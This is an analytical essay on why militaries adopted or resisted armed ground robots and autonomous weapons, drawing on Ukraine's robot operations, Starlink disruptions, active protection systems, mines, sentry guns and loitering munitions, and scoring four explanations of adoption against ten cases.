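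In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used ground robots and aerial drones to take prisoners. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that as an explosive robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside held up a piece of cardboard offering to surrender. Aerial drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. The position had withstood two earlier assaults by a neighbouring unit. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Robot counterattack! Ukraine rolls gun-‘bots into brutal Pokrovsk battle* (2025) described another brigade's machine-gun robots firing on Russian troops from almost point-blank range.

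Zinkevych's unit, now called NC13, says that it also held a position for 45 days in 2025 with one robot and its machine gun. Soldiers must have reloaded and recharged the robot, and how impressive this is depends on how hard the Russians tried to take the position. By the unit's account, the robot did roughly the job that SWORDS did behind its sandbags. A machine gun on a tripod would have been a poor substitute in Ukraine, since it needs a soldier beside it in a trench that drones can see.

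NC13 reports more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and over 400 strikes. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, by which Zinkevych means the number of soldiers robots replaced on such missions. He gives the example of a dugout that two explosive robots cleared in place of up to eight soldiers. The claim is generous, because 400 strikes at eight soldiers each come to only 3,200, and not every soldier in an assault would have died.

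### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The Third Army Corps, which includes NC13, used robots throughout its autumn offensive, Operation Vivaldi. The corps says it retook 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russians in the offensive. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) describes robots that each fired two grenade launchers at a Russian position, then drove into the shelter and exploded. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reports that heavy drones dropped attack robots more than ten kilometres behind the front.

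24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's report in Russian from 6 November, describes a later, larger attack by the corps, which sent 28 ground robots against a Russian motor rifle division near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Eighteen robots each carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers. Two had Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, which can reach about 2,200 metres, to suppress the defenders, and eight were packed with explosives. No Ukrainian infantry took part.

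Russian sources say that FPV drones and air-dropped bombs stopped the robots, and Ukrainian accounts do not really dispute this. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, concedes that the Russian drones won this time, but expects Ukraine to build enough robots for a later attack to get through. 24 Канал calls the attack a victory because it set a precedent, although it did not reach its objective.

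Like any vehicle in the kill zone, the robots were exposed to drones. Ukrainian ground robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, so a five-kilometre approach takes at least 20 minutes in full view of drones that are many times faster. The 18 launcher robots carried 36 shots in total. 24 Канал also warns that jamming will make such attacks hard to scale up, which is a different problem from the one Russian accounts describe.

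Robots have done better when they had drone support and faced small groups. Noone describes how three aerial drones and two robots with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped into a few buildings north of Dobropillya. Numbers alone evidently do not make up for losing control of the air just above the ground.

### Who fires, and what the software does

Ukraine's armed ground robots are mostly remotely operated. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, describes NC13's operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region using handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees they could see on a black-and-white video feed.

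The software mostly helps with driving. Bidochko writes that most systems called autonomous follow a preset route or steer round simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. She cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that at most 1% of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot at the Kinburn Spit. The robot's gun had AI-assisted targeting, but such software can help a gunner find and follow a target without itself choosing the target. The soldiers say the robot engaged targets, but Noone calls the outcome of the raid unclear.

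One operator can usually control only one robot. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, said in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) that Ukrainians had experimented with autonomous navigation but that it was especially hard to make reliable on the ground. As in the off-road trials, a ground robot needs constant attention from its operator, who must also keep talking to the pilots of the drones overhead.

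This makes c, the running cost in the formula, larger than a robot's low price would lead one to expect. In March 2026 a robot fetched a casualty near Pokrovsk over a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours, and the robot kept going after a drone hit it. Few armies at peace would tie up a crew for half a day to move one person 12 kilometres.

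### Jamming and the October speed limit

Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes through the kill zone now run 15 to 20 kilometres. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relays on aerial drones and Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that Starlink had made attacks like the one at Dobropillya possible because its connections last longer than radio links and are harder to jam. SpaceX blocked Russian military use of the service in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage.

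That advantage is not secure. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use. Even without jamming, the terminals often lack the bandwidth for the continuous video a fighting robot needs. When the video fails, the robot may stop in a crater or on an open road, where the unit may lose it.

On 14 October, Ukrainian units began to lose contact with fast-moving drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The cause was a speed limit, although Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) makes it sound like a complete outage. According to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), a presidential adviser wrote on Telegram that SpaceX had stopped the service from working above 160 kilometres an hour. A Ukrainian corps reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only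 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, and cancelled some missions. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), some units lost contact at speeds as low as 72 kilometres an hour.

Reports disagree about the cause. Militarnyi reports that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the American military and ultimately the president decide such limits. The White House anonymously denied any involvement. A Ukrainian charity that supplies drones did not rule out a software fault. Ukraine's defence ministry said on the 15th that the system was working again, but Militarnyi reported a day later that service had not been fully restored.

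The speed limit probably did not affect ground robots directly. The lowest speed at which anyone reported a dropout was nearly five times a typical robot's top speed, and ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine already cut out at a little over 70 kilometres an hour. But the limit did hamper some of the drones that work with robots, and it showed Ukrainian commanders that someone in another country can change the link overnight.

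### The arithmetic of loss

When robots cost little, a unit can tolerate more failed trips. If each trip succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, a delivery takes 1/s trips on average. If every failure destroys the robot and the successful one comes home, the unit loses an average of 1/s − 1 robots per delivery. That is one robot for every nine deliveries at s = 0.9 and one for every delivery at s = 0.5.

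Bidochko explains the economics with the rescue of a Ukrainian soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to reach him, and the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. The table applies the arithmetic to four prices. The $20,000 price is an assumption for a simple Ukrainian supply robot, and the others are American prices for armed robots or larger vehicles.

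| Price of one robot | Six robots lost in the rescue | Average loss per delivery, s = 0.5 | Average loss per delivery, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (assumed) | $120,000 | $20,000 | $2,200 |
| $200,000 (SWORDS) | $1.2 million | $200,000 | $22,000 |
| $650,000 (US Army's limit for its next robots) | $3.9 million | $650,000 | $72,000 |
| $3 million (Robotic Combat Vehicle) | $18 million | $3 million | $333,000 |

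Most governments would pay $120,000 to save a soldier, and many would pay $18 million, though they might not own seven Robotic Combat Vehicles to send. Price therefore matters less for a single rescue than for thousands of ordinary deliveries. At 25,000 deliveries a month and s = 0.9, the army would lose about 2,800 robots a month. Replacing them would cost roughly $56 million at the assumed Ukrainian price and over $8 billion at the price of a Robotic Combat Vehicle.

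The rescue is very weak evidence about the real value of s. One success in seven attempts gives an estimate of 14%, but any value from under 1% to about 46% is statistically consistent with it. People also retell the rescue because it was unusual. If four trips in five succeed, a run of six failures before a success happens about once in 15,600 deliveries, or roughly five times in the first 100,000 missions of the year.

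Other figures narrow the range. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. That brigade cannot be typical, because if all 230 units had lost two a day in August, they would have lost about 14,000 robots on 25,000 missions and used up the whole planned purchase in under two months. The purchase also gives a rough lower limit on survival. If Ukraine had received all 25,000 robots and lost every one by the end of August, each would have lasted about 4.5 missions, which means robots survived at least 78% of trips. Robots that units already had or bought for themselves could lower that limit somewhat. A robot can also survive a trip without delivering anything, so s may be lower.

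Failures are also correlated, because a second robot on the same road faces the same mines and the same drone crews, who now know where to look. A commander who has lost three robots on one route should change the route before estimating the chance of losing a fourth.

### Russia, with the same need

Russia tested an armed ground robot, the Uran-9, in combat in Syria years before Ukraine did so in its own war. The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle with a 30mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and its crew drives and fires it remotely from another vehicle. In 2018, researchers from a Russian defence ministry institute described the results of the tests at a conference. In built-up areas, operators could control it only from 300 to 500 metres away, although it was designed to be controlled from several kilometres. They lost contact for up to a minute 17 times and for up to an hour and a half twice.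 The gun sometimes failed to fire on command, and the vehicle could not shoot accurately while moving.

The researchers doubted that ground robots would manage ordinary combat tasks for another ten to fifteen years. Russia nevertheless announced the next year that the Uran-9 had entered service. It has played no prominent part in Ukraine. The Uran-9's faults resembled those of SWORDS, but Russian officials declared it a success, which suggests that a military can adopt a robot for prestige even if it has little need for it and rarely uses it afterwards.

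Since 2022 Russian soldiers have faced much the same drones as Ukrainian ones. If need alone decided adoption, Russia's use of ground robots should look like Ukraine's. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, at least 20 of them confirmed in combat, but far fewer missions than Ukraine's. Defense One reports that Russia uses robots for strikes by one-way attack drones and occasionally to evacuate the wounded, but not to take positions. This is slightly too strong, since footage from March 2024 showed Ukrainian drones attacking Russian tracked robots with grenade launchers near the village of Berdychi.

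A defender of the need explanation can plausibly reply that Russia sets V lower, since its army has kept up infantry assaults despite heavy losses into the fifth year of the war, while Ukraine is short of soldiers. Russia's loss of Starlink may also explain part of the gap, though it came only in February 2026, when Ukraine was already well ahead. Horowitz's organisational costs are a third possible reason, because Ukraine gave young units room to experiment and then rewarded them for results. Russia's record shows that heavy losses alone are not enough to make an army adopt ground robots.

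### What the war changed

In Ukraine, resistance to ground robots themselves has largely disappeared. Soldiers use them rather than walk through the kill zone, and the army has built schools, workshops and a budget around them. Foreign armies that have watched the war are copying the supply robots first.

Ukrainian forces also accept armed ground robots, but less widely than supply robots. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. But robots cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can, and Ukrainian industry does not make enough of them for mass attacks. In one brigade with its own ground-robot battalion, combat is still only 2% of the robots' work. Price does not explain this, because a robot that carries shells and one that carries a machine gun share much of the same machinery.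 Supply runs use known routes and need few decisions, whereas an assault needs a steady link and quick judgement throughout. The difficulty of controlling robots still limits their use, even among soldiers who badly want them to do more.

Ukraine's experience also has not tested part of the older resistance. American officers feared that a robot might turn its gun on the soldiers next to it. NC13's robots attack without infantry or hold a position alone, with their operators in a command centre, so there are usually no friendly soldiers nearby. Ukraine has shown that an army will use armed ground robots in place of its soldiers, but there is much less evidence about whether soldiers will accept working alongside them.

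The war has advanced autonomy least in choosing targets. Ukrainians most want software that lets a robot navigate without GPS and continue its mission or return after losing its link, so that one operator can supervise several robots. Tollast expects them to solve autonomous driving eventually. If Russia finds a cheap way to block Starlink before then, Ukrainian commanders will have to choose between pulling armed robots back within reach of a cable or radio and letting them fire without an operator.

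## Whether the dividing line is the domain or the target

Armed ground robots would be much easier to accept if they shot only at drones. Armies already let machines on the ground fire at rockets and shells without a human order, so the dividing line may be the target rather than the domain. On this view, militaries accept automatic fire at machines and projectiles but hesitate over automatic fire at people, whether the weapon operates in the air or on the ground. Pentagon policy partly follows this distinction, exempting supervised defences from senior review only if they fire at equipment.

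### Tanks that shoot down rockets

An active protection system is point defence for an armoured vehicle. The best known is Trophy, from the Israeli company Rafael. *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* (Lappin) describes four radar antennas around the turret that watch every direction. When an object approaches, the software works out from its speed and path whether it will enter a protected zone around the vehicle. If so, one of two rotating launchers fires a small blast of pellets at it. According to Leonardo DRS (2023), which sells Trophy in the United States, the system ignores anything that poses no danger to the vehicle.

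Active protection systems have to fire too quickly for a human to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop a common rocket-propelled grenade only if the shooter was at least 30 to 100 metres away. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) counts 17 models of active protection system, all of which go from detection to firing without a human. The crew can only switch the system on or off. After Trophy's first success in combat, on the Gaza border in March 2011, the soldiers were not sure anyone had fired a missile at them, according to an Israeli officer quoted in DefenceTalk's *First anti-tank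 missile interception for the Trophy system*.

In the 2006 war in Lebanon, anti-tank missiles hit about 50 Israeli Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20, causing 23 crew casualties. In Gaza in 2014, with Trophy fitted to the newest Merkavas, Israel had no confirmed tank losses. The comparison somewhat overstates Trophy's effect because the enemy was different. An analysis quoted by the Congressional Research Service also credits heavy armour and Israeli tactics.

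Trophy provides the best evidence for the target explanation. Its software destroys an incoming rocket by itself, then calculates where the shooter is and passes the location to the crew, who decide whether to fire back. However, the rocket arrives in a fraction of a second, while the crew has more time to respond to the shooter, so the need for speed alone could also explain this division of work.

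The US Army's record fits the target explanation less well. Soviet engineers had a working active protection system, Drozd, by the early 1980s, at about the time the US Navy was putting Phalanx on its ships. American engineers had been working on active protection since the 1950s, but in 2013 American, British and Canadian evaluators still judged the available systems "too high risk". The Army signed its first requirement to buy one in October 2016. If only the target mattered, the Army should have been as willing to fire automatically at rockets as the Navy was at missiles.

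One reason for the delay was that fragments from an interception can injure infantry beside the tank. The Congressional Research Service warned that crews might have to switch the system off near their own soldiers or in towns, where rockets are most likely. In an article from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, *A shield that strikes back*, Rafael puts the risk to a nearby soldier or civilian at less than 1%. If the risk were a full 1% for each soldier in each interception, nine soldiers beside a tank would have a 36% chance of at least one casualty over five interceptions. Switching Trophy off would not make them safe, because they would also be in danger if the rocket hit the tank.

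American sergeants raised the same problem in September 2022, when they tried Iron Fist, another Israeli system, on the Bradley. According to *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), they wanted the commander to be able to put protection zones on standby while soldiers got in and out. Although the system's target was a projectile, they still wanted a way to stop it because of the people nearby.

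### Guns over bases

Land-based defences against rockets, shells and drones raised fewer objections, perhaps because the weapon usually stays inside a guarded base and fires upwards. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reported that the Army's land-based Phalanx guns in Iraq had stopped 177 incoming attacks with no reported mishaps. SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. That figure includes defences on ships and systems that usually wait for a human to approve the shot, so it shows how many countries have the capability, not how many use it.

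SIPRI also noted that some ship defences can fire at surface craft, such as fast attack boats, as well as at missiles. It thought land-based systems differ in this respect mainly because a wrong shot on land is more likely to hit bystanders. Even when a military accepts an autonomous weapon, the domain seems to affect which targets it will let the weapon engage.

The pressure to shoot down drones is pushing the Pentagon to use automatic counter-drone weapons faster. In the memo of 5 November 2026 that Vincent obtained, Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He was writing about counter-drone weapons in general, not only automatic ones, but a defence secretary would be very unlikely to write that about machines that fire at people.

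### Mines

Anti-personnel landmines are a difficulty for both descriptions, because they work on the ground and kill people automatically. An army that objected either to automated weapons on land or to automated attacks on people should reject them.

Most governments reject anti-personnel mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws them but allows mines that only a vehicle sets off, so it draws the line by target. But five countries near Russia have decided they need anti-personnel mines after all. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, and according to MAG, a charity that clears mines, Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence calls the mines an effective and rather inexpensive way to disrupt infantry advancing on foot. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Finland,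 Lithuania and Poland also plan to manufacture them.

Ukraine is still a member, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the other members say the treaty does not allow. The United States never joined. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American mines and let regional commanders decide when to use mines designed not to stay active.

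According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), 162 countries remain bound by the Mine Ban Treaty. Campaigners recorded 6,929 people killed or wounded by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Nobody has attributed nearly as many casualties to software that picks its own targets.

Military need and price explain the five withdrawals better than either the domain or the target. These countries gave up the mines in quieter times and reversed that decision when they feared an invasion. Armies may also find a mine easier to accept than a robot because the mine does not move. The commander decides where to lay it and can tell friendly troops to stay away, though this does not protect a farmer who walks there ten years later.

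### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a turret that can automatically detect, track and, in some versions, shoot intruders. SIPRI found only three models in 2017. It compared them to the guns that protect ships, but sentry guns fire smaller rounds and are usually aimed at people. An army that already uses Phalanx guns to shoot down mortar shells over its bases could use much the same idea against someone approaching the fence.

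South Korea developed two of the three for possible use along its border with the North. Korea University and Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1, which SIPRI dates to 2006, and DODAAM followed in 2010 with the Super aEgis II. Sources disagree on whether South Korea ever put them in the Demilitarized Zone. The newspaper Stars and Stripes reported in 2010 that armed robots were in place there, but SIPRI later concluded that South Korea had not deployed the two systems in the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. By 2017 the SGR-A1 had been retired, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were reportedly using the Super aEgis II to guard air bases and other sites.

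The Super aEgis II could apparently work without a human. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DODAAM will change most of its safety features at a customer's request, so that software both detects the intruder and fires. It is unclear whether any owner has ever used the gun in that mode on people. In normal use, an operator checks maps and video to see what set off the alarm. It is usually an animal, which is a good reason to keep the operator.

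Israel uses the third model, Rafael's Sentry Tech, along the Gaza border. Soldiers in a control room decide when it fires.

The sentry gun and the land-based Phalanx are about the best comparison available, since both are automatic guns in fixed positions on land. Armies let the Phalanx choose its targets but, as far as outsiders know, keep a human in charge of the sentry gun. But their targets also differ in how much time they leave for a decision. A mortar shell lands within seconds, while a person walking at 1.5 metres per second needs about 11 minutes to cover the last kilometre. Even an officer with no moral objection to an autonomous sentry gun would therefore have little reason to leave out the human.

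### Harpy and the radar

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that finds and attacks radars, is a better test because speed is not the main reason for letting it choose its own targets. Korea Peace Now (2020), a campaign group, reports that South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997, nearly ten years before the first sentry gun.

*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign against autonomous weapons, describes most older automatic weapons as defensive, often fixed in place and close to their operators, with fixed "target profiles", meaning that their sensors responded only to certain kinds of object. Harpy, which attacks radars, is an offensive weapon that travels far from anyone who could stop it. It keeps only the narrow target profile, and that was enough for several militaries to buy it. An air defence radar is also one of the few targets that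 can be identified by its own signal, since nothing else on a battlefield transmits quite like it.

Harpy targets radars but can still kill their crews, and Patriot and Phalanx can fire automatically at crewed aircraft. The target explanation therefore works only if "target" means what the sensor detects, not who dies. Some militaries seem comfortable with that distinction.

### The last stretch in Ukraine

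Most self-steering drones in Ukraine are less autonomous than Harpy. A human picks the target on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming is most likely to cut the link. Just Security describes a more capable version in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets within the group, and detonate by itself.

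How far this goes beyond ordinary guidance depends on the time between the human's choice and the attack. If a vehicle can move at 5 metres per second in any direction, then twenty seconds after an operator selects it, it must be within 100 metres, an area of about 0.03 square kilometres. After twenty minutes, it could be anywhere within 6 kilometres, an area of 113 square kilometres, which is 3,600 times as large. With the shorter delay the software is following a particular vehicle, but with the longer one it has to search and may well find a different vehicle.

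The Pentagon has not explained whether a human's decision to attack a formation still covers its individual members after they scatter. Just Security gives the example of a person who sends a swarm of semi-autonomous drones after a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later. The drones might then look for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

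### Has software chosen a person to kill?

The most often cited case is the Kargu-2 in Libya. The argument over it began with a report introduced by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The disputed passage, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how government forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters with armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

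The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom. A later paragraph mentions significant casualties among the retreating forces but again attributes the attacks to both kinds of aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the US military academy at West Point, points out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. An operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision, so a drone without a link might have been finishing an attack on a target that a human chose. "Find" suggests more autonomy, but the panel described the drones' programming, not what they did in a particular attack.

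Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM played down what its Kargu-2 could do, although arms companies usually exaggerate their products' abilities. The denial suggests that STM expected a reputation for making machines that choose human targets would hurt its business, whereas Harpy's autonomy has been a selling point for thirty years. Both weapons fly, so the domain cannot explain the difference.

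Russia's V2U drone is the most serious recent candidate for a weapon that has selected a person as a target on its own. Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, called it autonomous. Even if that description is right, it doesn't establish whether a V2U has targeted a person. SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard is right to call autonomous weapons a battlefield reality in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, but that broader claim doesn't settle the question either.

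As of December 2026, there is good evidence that such weapons exist but no publicly confirmed case of software choosing a particular person and killing them without a human having selected the target. It may have happened anyway. A crater looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the people with the drone's records have little reason to publish them. Outside researchers mostly rely on what companies and governments disclose. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) compiles details of 24 loitering munitions from open sources that include sales brochures and press releases, which are better evidence of what a weapon might do than of how anyone has used it.

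### The cases side by side

The grid shows whether militaries let a machine make the final choice of target. It leaves out remotely operated weapons.

| Where the weapon works | Missiles, shells and drones | Vehicles, ships, crewed aircraft and radars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Little public evidence | Yes: Harpy, and reportedly V2U | Disputed: Kargu-2 |
| Sea | Yes: Phalanx, Aegis | Aircraft in automatic modes; humans mostly choose which ships to attack | No confirmed case |
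| Land | Yes: Trophy, land-based Phalanx, Patriot | Yes: anti-vehicle mines, and Patriot in automatic mode | Anti-personnel mines in some armies; sentry guns normally wait for a human |

The target clearly explains the pattern better than the domain does. Most of the refusals are in the right-hand column, as they would be if the target decided the matter. If the domain decided it, the bottom row would be mostly refusals, but that row has more automatic weapons than any other.

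Anti-personnel mines fit neither the domain explanation nor the target explanation, because many militaries have used them even though they operate on the ground and target people. The US Army's long delay over active protection is an awkward case for the target explanation, because the targets were rockets. Anti-vehicle mines and Patriot are also awkward for it if the people inside a vehicle or an aircraft count as the target.

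### What the domain still explains

Armed drones and armed ground robots are mostly missing from the grid because a human aims them, so reluctance to let machines choose human targets cannot explain why the ground robots came so much later. A Predator crew and a SWORDS operator would both have been shooting at people and deciding on each shot themselves. Yet a Predator first fired in combat in October 2001, while the Army never let SWORDS fire a shot in Iraq. Armed ground robots did not become a regular part of any war until Ukraine began using them in late 2024, about 23 years after the Predator's first strike.

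Sentry guns complicate this reply. By about 2007, only six years after the Predator's first strike, Israel had Sentry Tech, a remotely operated ground weapon that soldiers aim at people. It stands in a chosen position on a border, with a reliable connection and no friendly infantry walking in front of it. The long delay therefore applies to armed robots that have to drive, not to remote-controlled guns on land in general. The Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days also did a job much like a sentry gun's.

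## How well each explanation would have forecast adoption

Each explanation fits part of the record in hindsight, but it is harder to show that any of them would have helped forecast the outcome. A starting point is the U.S. Congress's goal, set in the defence authorisation act that became law on 30 October 2000, that a third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

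### The goals for 2010 and 2015

The law defined both fleets narrowly. The aircraft were the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force planned to have in 2010, plus at least 30 drones able to get through working enemy air defences. The ground vehicles were those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems. A 2020 article in FedScoop described the ground goal as 30% of all Army vehicles, which would have been a much larger goal. Congress also counted remotely controlled machines toward both goals, so neither required software that could drive or choose targets.

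The crewless share of the Air Force's deep-strike fleet was zero in 2010. The Air Force was flying Predators and Reapers around the clock by then, but they did not count because they could survive only where the enemy had weak air defences. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) describes a drone fleet of relatively affordable aircraft for "permissive environments". The Pentagon had planned something more capable, and in the early 2000s AFCEA described a programme to develop and field-test crewless combat aircraft by the end of the decade. Prototypes flew, but the Pentagon closed the joint programme in 2006 without buying any for service.

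The ground result is odder because the Army cancelled Future Combat Systems before buying its vehicles, so in 2015 the fleet that Congress had defined had no vehicles, crewed or uncrewed. Congress still missed its goal on any sensible reading, because no American brigade had an armed ground robot.

Congress's goal was not quite a forecast, because Congress may have chosen numbers it doubted in order to push the services. It also set aside $100 million for the work. Still, Congress expected drones to take over deep strike, which pilots valued highly, and armed drones spread instead through long patrols over enemies who could not shoot them down. Somebody who took service identity seriously in 2000 could have predicted that the Air Force would keep deep strike for pilots. The same person would probably have predicted that the Air Force would not arm the Predator, but it did so within months.

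### Later predictions

American officers continued to expect robots soon. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that General Lynch, who had lost soldiers under his command, proposed crewless tanks that would mirror crewed ones and halve the number of soldiers exposed to combat. Major General Walter Davis also wanted more armed robots, but said the country would first have to face the moral questions. Fifteen years later, the Army has no crewless tanks.

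In *Military Robots*, a staff college monograph, Army major McCafferty (2016) argued that robots were about to change war as air power had in the 1940s. He reasoned that Americans disliked casualties and that robots had become capable, cheap and accepted. He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. It holds up well for aerial drones, which he counted as robots, but badly for American ground forces. Use of ground robots did grow rapidly eight years later, in a country that was short of soldiers.

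After the Uran-9's trials in Syria, Russian researchers predicted that ground robots would be unfit for combat for a decade or more. They seem to have been too pessimistic, since Ukrainian robots attacked without infantry six years later.

The most precise recent American forecast came from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each.

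Ukraine misses its targets as well, though they are much higher. Washington Monthly (2026) gives an annual goal of 50,000 ground robots, compared with more than 7 million aerial drones. By late October the state procurement agency had contracted for just over 22,000 ground robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026), a post on an investment blog. That is less than half the goal but nearly double the agency's 2025 total.

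### What an observer could have measured

The explanations can be compared as forecasts only if each one has a signal that was observable before the outcome and a rule for turning that signal into a prediction.

Service identity shows up in budgets and career fields, so the rule used here predicts adoption only if the service was paying for the weapon from its regular budget and already had its own career field to operate it. Funding alone can mislead. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the idea. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, describes units that left their Shadows behind when they deployed because they had better drones available. The Army kept the programme until 2025, so a forecast based only on the budget would have counted it as a success for most of a decade.

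Controllability could be judged by how often operators lose contact, how often a human has to take over, and what surveys show about trust. This explanation predicts adoption if trials showed that operators could direct and stop the weapon where they meant to use it, and officers believed the results. No trust survey covered armed ground robots in the 2000s, so the older cases depend on trial reports and officers' remarks. Even good figures can seem to conflict. The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* repeats a report that one battalion's evacuation robots failed to reach the wounded in four cases out of five, while Ukraine's purchase figures imply that robots survive most of their trips. Both can be true, because a robot that turns back before reaching the wounded still survives the trip.

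Incident risk seems the easiest to measure, from publicised accidents and the time a weapon takes to return to service. The rule predicts rejection if the weapon has already had an accident or moved without a command. Return time would be a better measure, but it is often known too late to help, and a quick return does not guarantee that the military will keep the weapon. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, a crewless helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent request and cleared it for operations only in 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months. The helicopter returned to service, but in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

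Casualties and unit price measure need. The rule predicts that a military will adopt a weapon if the threat it is meant to counter has already killed soldiers or sailors, in any country's forces, and the military can afford the weapon in large numbers.

### Ten cases scored

Each row uses the signals as they were on the date shown. A case counts as adopted if the military bought the weapon in numbers and used it routinely within five years.

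| Case and date | Service identity | Controllability | Incident risk | Need and price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, US Navy, 1977 | Adopt, right | Adopt, right | Adopt, right | Adopt, right | Adopted |
| Armed Predator, US Air Force, mid-2000 | Reject, wrong | Adopt, right | Reject, wrong | Reject, wrong | Adopted |
| Land-based Phalanx, US Army, 2004 | Reject, wrong | Adopt, right | Reject, wrong | Adopt, right | Adopted |
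| Gladiator, US Marine Corps, 2005 | Reject, right | Reject, right | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Not adopted |
| Armed MULE, US Army, 2005 | Reject, right | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Reject, right | Not adopted |
| SWORDS, US Army, early 2007 | Reject, right | Reject, right | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Not adopted |
| MAARS, US Army, 2010 | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Adopt, wrong | Adopt, wrong | Not adopted |
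| Uran-9, Russia, 2018 | Reject, right | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Reject, right | Not adopted, though officially in service |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle, US Army, 2020 | Reject, right | Reject, right | Adopt, wrong | Reject, right | Not adopted |
| Armed ground robots, Ukraine, end of 2023 | Reject, wrong | Reject, wrong | Adopt, right | Adopt, right | Adopted |
| **Correct out of ten** | **7** | **8** | **4** | **6** | |

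Controllability forecasts adoption best. It fails on MAARS, which worked in demonstrations but was not adopted, and on Ukraine, where soldiers adopted robots with short-range, easily jammed control links. Service identity gets seven of the ten cases right, mainly because it predicts rejection in nine of them. All three of its errors are weapons that a military adopted.

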